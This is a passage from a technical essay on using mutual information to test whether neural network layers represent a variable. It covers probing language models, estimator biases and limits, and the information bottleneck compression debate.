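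A one-way permutation also meets both conditions for isomorphism, since x and T each determine the other. If one agent stored x and another stored T, they would have the same concept by that standard, but only the agent with x could feasibly compute the other's variable. The example shows a limit on what the theorems guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks hide variables this thoroughly. There is little reason to expect gradient descent to produce a one-way permutation by accident.

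### Wentworth's reply and later work

Wentworth fully accepted the objection. He replied that he had mainly been working on the representation of abstractions for the previous month and would probably keep doing so in the near future.

In their 2025 paper on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents ensure translation "in principle", and they write that agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. They also offer an intuition, not a theorem, for expecting a system to isolate the latent. Every mediator determines the natural latent, so the latent is the smallest mediator. A system that has to predict one part of its environment from another through a narrow channel should therefore tend to represent the latent as an intermediate step.

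*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual update on this research, still lists representation as an open problem. Wentworth writes that natural latents reveal a lot about what information needs to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. He also proposes a second line of research, training different networks on real-world data and looking for regularities in what they represent and how. He calls it wide open and less well understood than the study of physical systems.

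The essay *Condensation* explains Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name, which is about how to organise information. In its main analogy, clerks at an information desk answer questions using notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook labelled with a visitor's question, and the shorter the total length of those notebooks, the more efficient the system. If one notebook held all eleven flips, a clerk would have to fetch 11 bits to answer a question about the majority, whereas a separate notebook for the majority would hold 1 bit. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same data use approximately isomorphic variables.

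Condensation therefore rewards isolation, which mutual information does not measure. But the essay assumes that clerks follow instructions perfectly, and it does not count how much thinking they have to do. A notebook with the eleven flips scrambled would score the same as one with the originals, so condensation does not solve the problem of the one-way permutation.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a deterministic transformation of existing data can create new and useful information. They argue that Shannon's theory gives almost no help with this question, partly because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power.

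### Invertible encoders that do worse than raw pixels

Researchers who trained networks to maximise mutual information had found some years earlier that information can be present without being accessible. Several methods for learning from unlabelled images train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between two views of the same image. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) examined why these methods work. They warned that because invertible re-encoding leaves mutual information unchanged, maximising it may produce highly entangled representations, in which each coordinate mixes many factors.

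"On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning" (Tschannen et al., 2020) describes an experiment that split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and encoded each half with an invertible network. Because the networks were invertible, the true mutual information between the two encodings was the same for every setting of the weights. Training still raised both the estimated mutual information and the accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the digit from the encoded top half. It had made the digit more accessible to a linear decoder without adding any information about it.

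Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same design to make a linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The encoder started close to the identity function, so at first a linear classifier did as well as it did on raw pixels, with about 85% accuracy. As training went on, newly trained linear classifiers did worse than that, although the true mutual information never changed. They point out that a lossless compression format such as PNG would have a similar effect, since a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed file's raw bits than on the pixels.

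Tschannen and colleagues concluded that these methods succeeded mostly because of the design of their encoders and estimators, and that mutual information itself contributed little.

### The case for the strongest decoder

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) gives the most direct defence of mutual information as a test. Researchers often train a decoder to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from a language model's activations. Many preferred simple decoders because they thought a powerful one might learn the task itself and reveal nothing about the activations. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this preference is a mistake. If the question is how much information the activations T contain about the property Y, the quantity to estimate is I(T;Y), and the best decoder gives the best estimate.

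A decoder assigns a probability to each possible value of Y. Its cross-entropy C is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct value. C equals H(Y|T) plus the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the true ones, which is never negative. Therefore I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − C, and lowering C tightens the bound. For the scrambled flips, a decoder that always gives heads and tails equal probability has a C of 1 bit, so the bound is 0. A decoder with the full table has a C of 0, so the bound equals the true value, 1 bit.

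On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a representation encodes a property or the decoder has merely learned the task. A decoder that learns the scrambled majority has learned a real relationship between T and Y.

Pimentel and colleagues then applied the data processing inequality to BERT, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector. They considered it extremely unlikely that two vectors would coincide, because sentences are countable while vectors form a continuum. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for decoder-only models, which don't include BERT. If Pimentel and colleagues' assumption holds, BERT is invertible, so its vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged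 that this casts doubt on whether it makes sense to look for syntax in the vectors.

### What follows if the strongest decoder is best

By the same reasoning, an ideal decoder in the designer's experiment would give every injective layer the same score, I(X;Y). The designer could get that score without the network by training the decoder directly on X. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that a perfect decoder provides insights about the language and not about the representations.

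Real decoders are imperfect, and the experiments in "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" show how much this matters. The paper compares BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, across eleven languages. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 trained decoders. In English, the entropy of a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and the decoders left 0.39 bits of uncertainty with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Basque, they left 0.29 bits with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages.

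The Basque result cannot be true of the mutual information itself. If BERT's vector determines the word, as the paper assumes, it holds at least as much information as a vector computed from the word alone. The paper attributes the discrepancy to training on finite data, which left the BERT decoder further from the ideal. The difference between the two scores therefore partly reflects how easily a decoder learns from each representation.

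Pimentel and colleagues did not define this ease of extraction rigorously, but called for future work to do so. They warned that counting a decoder's layers would not be enough, because with enough units, a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite lesson, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A unique integer for each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but BERT's vectors are more useful. Their other example is an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the decrypted text. This holds if the key is fixed, or short enough to find with unlimited computing power. A random key as long as the document, used only once,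 would make the mutual information zero. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract.

Both sides agree on what mutual information measures but disagree about which question to ask. The best way to test whether Y is present is to use the strongest decoder available, though this usually reveals little about the network. Testing whether Y is accessible requires specifying what would be reading it.

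One way to specify the reader is by how much data it has seen. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call the 2020 conclusion "rather unintuitive". They replace the ideal observer with an agent that starts from a prior belief and learns from a finite number of examples. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the reduction in the agent's surprise about Y when it also sees T, averaged over the true distribution. Under this measure, processing can add information. Seeing T can also hurt, because an agent with little data may learn spurious patterns. In their experiments, when examples were very scarce, an agent that used BERT's high-dimensional vectors did worse than one that used a simple categorical distribution.

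Under standard conditions, the agent's score approaches the Shannon value as the data grow, provided its prior allows for the truth. With the scrambled flips, the agent can get there only by memorising the codes. After 1,000 random labelled examples, a learner has seen about 790 of the 2,048 codes. It can answer those correctly but must guess the rest, so it is right about 69% of the time. With the original flips, a learner that considers counting heads needs only a handful of examples to predict the majority every time.

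## Errors in estimating mutual information

The earlier sections used exact values of I(T;Y), which require the full joint distribution of T and Y. That distribution is easy to list for eleven coin flips but impossible to list for a trained network, so an experimenter has to estimate the mutual information from N recorded pairs of activations and ground-truth values. A simulator defines the distribution of Y, so its designer usually knows H(Y) exactly. The difficulty is in estimating H(Y|T).

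### Binning

The simplest method divides the range of each activation into intervals, counts the samples in each cell, and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) calls this the "plug-in" method. On average, it underestimates entropy and overestimates mutual information.

The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average. For a variable with K cells, true probabilities p and frequencies q observed in N samples, the estimate is −Σ q ln q, which equals −Σ q ln p minus Σ q ln(q/p). The first term averages to the true entropy because each q equals its p on average. The second is the divergence of q from p, which is never negative, so subtracting it lowers the estimate. When every cell holds many samples, the divergence is close to ½ Σ (q − p)²/p. The variance of each q is p(1 − p)/N, so the divergence averages about Σ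 (1 − p)/(2N), or (K − 1)/(2N) nats.

Mutual information is H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y), where H(T,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose T has K_T cells and Y has K_Y values. If T and Y are independent, the pair has K_T × K_Y cells, so its entropy is underestimated the most. Because that entropy is subtracted, the three errors add up to an upward bias of (K_T − 1)(K_Y − 1)/(2N) nats.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the same formula and connects it to a classical theorem that, for independent variables, 2N times the estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with mean (K_T − 1)(K_Y − 1). In Bâ's example, an insurance portfolio with three age classes and four classes of claim has a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

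The bias grows quickly with the number of activations. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and the activations T are pure noise, each falling into one of ten equally likely bins. The true mutual information is zero, but with 10,000 samples the average estimates are as follows.

| Noise activations | Cells | Samples per cell | Average estimate of I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0006 bits |
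| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.007 bits |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.08 bits |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 bits |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 bits |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.000001 | 1.00 bits |

The formula holds only when cells contain many samples, so for ten activations it gives an absurd 500,000 nats. The 10,000 samples form about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a one in 10 billion chance of sharing a cell, so the chance that any pair does is about 0.5%. Every occupied cell therefore almost certainly contains one sample, and so one value of Y. T then determines Y in the observed table, which makes the estimate of H(Y|T) zero and the estimate of I(T;Y) the full H(Y). A real layer may have thousands of activations, and 40 activations with just two bins each already give about a trillion cells. Binned estimates of I(X;T) have a related problem, covered in the next section, and mostly measure how tightly the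 activations cluster.

Wider bins reduce this bias but put different activations in the same bin. Binned activations cannot carry more information about Y than T does, and they can carry much less. For example, the earlier unit stores the eleven coin flips as the digits of a binary fraction. With eight equal bins, the bin reveals only the first three flips, so it carries 0.14 bits about the majority and none about the parity.

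### Bias corrections

An experimenter can subtract the expected bias. Miller proposed the first such correction in 1955, and *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) explains that the uncorrected bias persists until samples far outnumber cells. In Bâ's simulations, the corrected estimates centre near the true value. The correction is a constant, so it does not make the estimate more variable.

With vectors of activations, it is unclear how many cells to use in the correction. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) points out that experimenters typically don't know the true number, and that the number of occupied cells is only a lower bound. In the example of ten noise activations, neither number works. If we count all 10 billion cells, the correction subtracts 500,000 nats from an estimate of 0.69 nats (1 bit). If we count only occupied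 cells, T and the pair (T,Y) each have 10,000, so their corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 1 bit.

*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) reviews more sophisticated corrections. For one of them, Liam Paninski (2003) considered estimators that are weighted sums of the number of cells holding one sample, two samples and so on, and chose the one with the smallest upper bound on its error. Paninski also proved that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, because the average of anything computed from N samples is a polynomial in the cell probabilities and entropy is not.

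In the noise example, if every cell holds at most one sample, the table looks the same whether Y is unrelated to T or T determines Y by an arbitrary rule, so no calculation on the counts can distinguish these cases. An estimator has to make a further assumption, for example that similar activations tend to go with similar values of Y.

### Nearest neighbours

*Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, replaces fixed bins with distances between samples. For each sample, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of T and Y, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in T alone and in Y alone. If the variables are dependent, these counts are small, because samples with similar T also have similar Y. The resolution is finer where samples are denser, because neighbours there are closer.

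For each sample, a variant for a Y with few values finds the k-th nearest neighbour among samples with the same Y, then counts all m samples within that distance. For a fair coin Y, the estimate is roughly the average of log₂(2k/m). If T is noise, about half of the nearby samples have the other value of Y, so m is about 2k and the estimate is about zero. If T separates the two values, m equals k and the estimate is 1 bit. The method therefore gives the right answer for ten noise activations, where binning gives 1 bit.

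Nearest-neighbour estimators can also underestimate mutual information when most activations are irrelevant to Y. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one activation equals Y, and a thousand others are independent noise from a standard normal distribution. The true mutual information is 1 bit. The squared distance between two samples averages 2,000 if they have the same Y and 2,001 if they do not, with a standard deviation of about 89. A sample's nearest neighbours are therefore almost as likely to have the other value of Y, and the estimate is close to zero.

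Multiplying the informative activation by 100 would make the two groups easy to separate, and the estimate would rise to about 1 bit. The true mutual information would stay the small because the rescaling is injective. Estimates therefore depend on the encoding. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that no estimator can be invariant to every possible re-encoding. They also report that traditional methods often break down when T and Y together have more than about ten dimensions.

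The method also has trouble with strong dependence, because it treats samples as evenly spread within the distance to the k-th neighbour. If T and Y are continuous and nearly determine each other, the samples lie along a thin curve, and the neighbours are too far apart for the method to detect how thin it is. With 10,000 samples and k = 1, the original method cannot return more than about 9.8 nats, even if the true value is infinite. This limit matters little when Y has only a few bits of entropy.

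### Neural estimators

The previous section derived the inequality I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − C, where C is a decoder's cross-entropy. This is the Barber–Agakov bound, which is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. If q(y|t) is the probability that the decoder gives to the value y after seeing activations t, we can also write the bound as:

I(T;Y) ≥ average of ln [q(y|t)/p(y)].

A designer knows p(y) and can use the bound as it stands. When both variables are complicated, such as two images, p(y) is unknown. Neural estimators avoid it by training a critic, a network f that takes a pair (t, y) and returns a number. The critic defines a decoder, q(y|t) = p(y)e^f(t,y)/Z(t), where Z(t) is the average of e^f(t,y) over values of y drawn without regard to t. When we put this into the bound, p(y) cancels:

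I(T;Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − average of ln Z(t).

Three popular estimators differ in how they treat the second term.

- **MINE** replaces the average of ln Z(t) with the logarithm of the average of Z(t), which is at least as large. The experimenter computes it from shuffled pairs, in which each t comes with the y of another sample.
- **NWJ**, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses the fact that ln z is at most z/e. This replaces the logarithm with an average of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs.
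- **InfoNCE** works on batches of K pairs. For each t, it divides e^f for the true y by the average of e^f over all K values of y in the batch, then averages the logarithm of this ratio.

For the report that is right 90 percent of the time, the best critic f for MINE returns ln 1.8 when the report matches the coin and ln 0.2 when it does not. The average of f over real pairs is 0.37 nats. Over shuffled pairs, e^f is 1.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so its average is 1. MINE subtracts the logarithm of that average, which is zero, so its bound is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, the exact mutual information.

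### Limits on large values

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log K, where K is the batch size. The numerator of its ratio is also one of the K terms averaged in the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed K. With a batch of 256, the limit is 8 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128, and InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits when the true value was 8.

MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon showed in 2019 that the variance of their estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Suppose the critic f is perfect, so that e^f equals the ratio r = p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y)). Over shuffled pairs, r averages 1. The average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over real pairs, which is at least e^I, where I is the mutual information in nats. With N shuffled pairs, the variance of the estimated average of r is therefore at least (e^I −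 1)/N. At 20 bits and 10,000 pairs, this variance is at least 104, while the true average is 1. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's range, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on lower bounds for mutual information in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a procedure computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution, then for N of at least 50 its bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with 96% probability. With 10,000 samples, that is about 34 bits. Certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 samples.

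The proof starts from a distribution over a very large number of values and replaces its rarest values with a shorter list of equally likely ones. In N draws from either distribution, a rare value is unlikely to appear twice, so the two samples show the same pattern of repeats. The replacement has low entropy, which limits its mutual information with any other variable. A procedure that must be correct for the replacement must therefore return an equally low estimate for the original.

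McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in a theorem stating that MINE gives accurate estimates from a sample that grows only polynomially. The proof applied an inequality for bounded variables to e^f as though e^f had the same range as f. The corrected sample size grows exponentially. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a sample exponential in the mutual information.

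### When Y has only a few bits

These limits matter little when Y is a yes-or-no variable. Its mutual information with T is at most 1 bit, far below InfoNCE's ceiling of 8 bits and the 34 bits of McAllester and Stratos. For a fair coin Y, the ratio r never exceeds 2, so the variance of its average is at most 1/N. The limits do matter for I(X;T), or for a Y that describes the whole state of a simulated world.

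When Y is small, the main risks are that the critic or decoder overfits its training sample or underfits the real relationship. A large critic can memorise which activations came with which value of Y. If the experimenter then scores it on the same samples, ten noise activations can again appear to carry 1 bit. Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked this overfitting with 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of mutual information. The estimate on training data rose past the true value without any visible change in the curve, while the estimate on held-out data peaked and then collapsed.

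A designer can avoid the problem by drawing fresh samples from the simulator and scoring a decoder on those. If the decoder's probabilities always lie between 1% and 99%, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that its true average loss is less than about 0.1 bits above its average loss on 10,000 fresh samples. A decoder that is always right and gives 99% to the correct answer would then give a lower bound of at least 0.88 bits out of 1. The bound is still valid if the decoder is too weak, but it may be far below I(T;Y). If only a restricted set of decoders is allowed, the target becomes usable information, which has its own guarantees. A later section covers it.

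Even on fresh samples, MINE can overestimate mutual information. It subtracts the logarithm of an average over a finite sample, and this logarithm is too low on average.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers test estimators on data whose mutual information they can calculate. For years they mostly used normal distributions, whose mutual information can be calculated from correlations alone. In 2023, *Beyond Normal*, by Czyż and colleagues, introduced a set of 40 tasks that includes long-tailed distributions and sparse interactions. It makes hard tasks from easy ones by applying injective maps to the data, which leave mutual information unchanged. For example, wrapping normal data into a spiral makes the mutual information much harder to estimate without changing its true value.

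Abdelaleem and colleagues ran their own procedure on all 40 tasks. It trains the critic until the estimate on held-out data peaks, then takes the training estimate at that point. It repeats this on smaller subsets of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample. If the estimates from the subsets do not follow a straight line, it reports failure. On 25-dimensional spirals with a true value of 1.02 nats, a plain InfoNCE estimator gave 0.70 and the new procedure gave 0.97 ± 0.24. On 50-dimensional normal data with a true value of 1.62 nats, InfoNCE gave 1.40 and the new procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03.

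The procedure worked well when a few hidden dimensions accounted for all the dependence. With ten hidden dimensions inside 500-dimensional data, 256 samples were enough to estimate mutual information of 4 bits accurately. With 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, the estimates were too low even with about 100,000 samples, because each dimension carried only a weak signal. For pairs of noisy images of the same handwritten digit, which share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. SMILE, another estimator, greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits as the sample grew.

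Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of estimator in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that none was best in every test. In one set of tests, they paired images of the same class, so that the two images shared only the label. With ten equally likely classes, their true mutual information is 2.3 nats. The tests used raw images of handwritten digits and embeddings (vectors computed by a trained network) of CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows each estimator's absolute error in nats. KSG is the method of Kraskov and colleagues, WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and the two versions of MINDE use diffusion models.

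| Estimator | Raw digit images | 16-number embeddings | 512-number embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE-J | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

On the 16-number embeddings, WKL's error equalled the true value at every level Foresti and colleagues tried, as it would if WKL always returned zero. MINDE-J was wrong by 4.06 nats even when the embeddings were independent and the true value was zero. Its error of 6.5 nats at the highest level puts its estimate outside the possible range, since the mutual information between two variables with ten classes cannot exceed 2.3 nats.

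The neural estimators that were nearly perfect on the photograph embeddings failed completely on the raw photographs. The embeddings cannot contain more information about the label than the photographs do, but a critic can learn it more easily from the embeddings. Neural estimates therefore partly reflect how accessible a variable is, as the BERT decoders' scores did in the previous section.

### Two studies of language models

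Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used mutual information to study whether language models plan ahead. In one experiment, they trained small models to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given a prompt that lists the edges. For the shorter paths, a prompt produces about 590,000 activation values below the final layer. The researchers trained another network to compress these into one of 256 codes, and similarly compressed the state behind each output token into one of 64. They then estimated mutual information between the codes by counting.

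With so few cells, binning can work well. For independent codes and N samples, the upward bias would be 255 × 63/(2N), or about 8,000/N nats, so about 800,000 samples would reduce it to 0.01 nats. Compression tends to lower the estimate, because the codes cannot share more information than the activations they summarise. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare measurements only with others from the same setting.

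Each graph in this experiment had two correct paths and a decoy path that led elsewhere. When a model solved a problem, the prompt's code had more mutual information with the correct path the model did not choose than with the decoy. For models trained in the standard way, the ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models keep information about alternative correct answers. Counting bias is unlikely to explain the difference, since a similar bias in both estimates would pull the ratio towards 1.

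The prompt also lists the decoy's edges, so an ideal observer of the full activations could probably identify both paths about equally well. The ratio therefore does not show that the activations contain more information about the alternative path. The compressing network learned to reconstruct activations from a single code, so it kept whatever accounted for most of their variation. The result supports the claim that the alternative path is more prominent in the activations than the decoy, but it does not show that the model uses the alternative path.

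Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* that the mutual information between a reasoning model's activations and the correct answer to a mathematics problem jumps at certain tokens as the model works, often at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". They computed the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) from 100 problems instead of estimating mutual information itself. HSIC measures whether problems with similar activations also have similar answers.

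With a suitable similarity function, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, but it isn't in bits, has no ceiling at H(Y), and changes when an injective map re-encodes the activations. Qian and colleagues report averages from 0.04 to 4.04 across models. With their similarity function, the formula they give cannot exceed about 1, so the larger figures must include some further scaling. They also prove theorems that link the model's error rate to true mutual information, but these theorems do not apply to HSIC values. Their scores can support the claim that, under this similarity function, dependence is stronger at some tokens than at others. An experiment that does not depend on the scale gives separate evidence that those tokens matter. Preventing the models from producing them substantially lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect.

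### False recoveries and missed ones

An estimate that is too high can make noise look like a recovered variable. Too many bins, a critic scored on its own training data, MINE's logarithm of a small average and an unstable diffusion estimator can all inflate the estimate. An experimenter can catch many such errors by shuffling Y among the samples and repeating the whole procedure, including any training. Shuffling destroys the real dependence, so the estimate should fall to about zero. For ten binned noise activations, it stays at 1 bit, which shows that the original estimate was inflated.

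An estimate that is too low can hide a variable that the layer contains. Wide bins, irrelevant activations that dominate the distances between neighbours, a weak critic and lossy compression all lower the estimate. Shuffling does not reveal these errors, because an estimator that always returns zero passes that test. A better check is to add an artificial activation that encodes Y, with roughly the form and scale a real one might have, and see whether the estimate rises to H(Y). If it doesn't, a low score for the original layer may come from the estimator. A low true value of I(T;Y) rules out recovery, but a low estimate does so only if the method would have found the variable had it been there.

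## The dispute over whether networks compress their input

A high I(T;Y) does not reveal what else a layer contains. I(X;T), the mutual information between the layer and the input, can help with this. Suppose that T takes finitely many values and the network adds no noise. X then determines T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) = H(T). Since I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y), the two scores differ by

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) = H(T|Y).

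If both scores equal H(Y), the layer is therefore isomorphic to Y and contains nothing else. Let Y be the majority of the eleven coin flips. I(X;T) is 11 bits for the untrained unit and 1 bit for the threshold unit. If I(X;T) fell from 11 bits to 1 during training while I(T;Y) stayed at 1 bit, the layer would have isolated the majority. Researchers call a fall in I(X;T) compression, and since 2017 they have disagreed about whether it happens.

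### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to define a good summary of X. The best summary T, which may involve some randomness, minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where the positive number β sets how much a bit about Y is worth. For the majority of the eleven flips, a copy of the input scores 11 − β, the number of heads scores 2.78 − β, the threshold unit scores 1 − β, and a constant scores 0. If β is greater than 1, nothing beats the threshold unit. I(X;T) is never less than I(T;Y), so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y), which is lowest when I(T;Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit. If β is less than 1, the best summary is a constant.

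In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied this idea to deep networks. They treated each layer as a summary of the input and suggested that training leads the layers to keep information about Y and discard the rest of X.

### A fitting phase and a compression phase

Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both scores in a small network during training. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, each with a yes-or-no label. The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units and a two-unit output layer. To measure a layer, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and counted how many inputs fell into each combination of bins. They plotted the scores on a graph called the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis.

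Each layer's curve had a short fitting phase, in which both scores rose, and then a much longer compression phase, in which I(X;T) fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that compression explains why deep networks do well on new inputs. They attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples and so moves the weights partly at random.

If this held in general, it would help the designer of a simulated environment, because ordinary training on Y would remove all other information from the layers.

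### Saturation

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that none of these claims holds in general. They reproduced the two phases with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single-unit model. The unit multiplies an input drawn from a standard normal distribution by a weight w, then applies tanh. Tanh saturates, meaning its output levels off near −1 and 1 for large inputs. With 30 bins, the binned I(X;T) depends on the weight as follows.

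| Weight w | Binned I(X;T) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 1.15 bits |

When the weight is tiny, every output falls into one of the two bins next to zero. At a weight of 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and at 100, nearly all fall in the two outermost bins. A network that starts with small weights and increases them during training would therefore appear to fit and then compress, even though the true I(X;T) is infinite at every nonzero weight. With ReLU, half of the outputs are zero and the other half spread over more bins of a fixed width as the weight grows, so the binned estimate keeps rising.

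Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that the randomness of small batches causes compression. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, produced about as much compression as training on small batches. They also found no clear link between compression and performance on new inputs, since networks could show either one without the other.

Another of their experiments gave networks inputs with one part that mattered for the task and another that did not. Information about the irrelevant part fell while the networks were fitting the task, with no separate compression phase. The total I(X;T) could still rise, so a rising total can hide the selective loss of information that recovery would involve.

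According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded during the paper's public review with a post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused Saxe and colleagues of estimating mutual information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list from a review by Bernhard Geiger, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

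### An objective that training cannot minimise

Amjad and Geiger examined training a deterministic network to minimise the bottleneck objective. The objective is infinite wherever I(X;T) is, as happens with continuous inputs and almost all weights of a tanh network. With finitely many inputs, the mutual information is piecewise constant in the weights, and so is the objective. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

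Several groups had nevertheless reported good classifiers trained with the bottleneck. Amjad and Geiger attribute these successes to departures from the original objective, such as adding noise to the network, including the final decision rule in T, or replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity.

They also point out that the objective ignores how a layer represents the class. In one of their examples, two networks preserve the class perfectly and have the same I(X;T), but a single cut-off separates the classes in the first network's output, while the second network's output requires a more complicated rule. The original and scrambled coin flips also have the same objective value for every β, so even a layer that minimises the objective may not make Y accessible.

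### Binning as a measure of clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, asked what the binned curves had measured, given that the true I(X;T) could not have fallen. Let Bin(T) be the list of bins that a layer's activations fall into. In a deterministic network, X determines T and T determines Bin(T), so H(Bin(T)|X) is zero and

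I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)).

The right-hand side depends only on how the 4,096 activation vectors are distributed among the cells, not on which input produced which vector. If every vector has its own cell, the entropy is ln 4096, or 8.3 nats. If the vectors divide evenly between two cells, it is 0.69 nats. A falling curve therefore means the activations are gathering into fewer cells.

Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves for the original network with different bin widths. As the bins shrank, the curves approached 8.3 nats, which is the true I(X;T) throughout training for almost all weights. Whether a compression phase appeared, and how large it was, depended on the bin width.

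They then built noisy networks of the kind described earlier, in which I(X;T) can really change. Each hidden layer computes

T = f(previous layer) + Z,

where Z is normal noise, drawn separately for each unit, with standard deviation σ. Later layers receive only the noisy values. Like the bins, the noise blurs every unit's output by the same amount. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images. With σ of 0.05 or 0.1 it made 50 or 51, with 0.2 it made 86, and with 0.5 it made 2,200. Small noise also left the internal representations similar to those of the noiseless network.

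The distribution of T is a mixture of normal distributions, each centred on a noiseless output. Goldfeld and colleagues estimated I(X;T) by running the network many times and computing the entropy of the mixture. They proved an error bound that falls with the square root of the sample size but grows exponentially with the number of units. For an error of about 0.8 nats in the small network, the bound required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the results.

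#### One unit and four inputs

A one-unit example shows how clustering lowers I(X;T). The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. The unit outputs tanh(wx + b) plus noise with σ = 0.01, and training adjusts w and b.

1. At first w is zero, so all four inputs give the same output and I(X;T) is zero.
2. As w grows, the four outputs move apart until the noise no longer confuses them, and I(X;T) approaches 2 bits.
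3. The bias settles near −2.3w, which places the steep part of the tanh between 1 and 3. The outputs for −3 and −1 then merge near −1, which leaves about 1.5 bits.
4. The output for 1 joins them, and I(X;T) approaches 0.81 bits.

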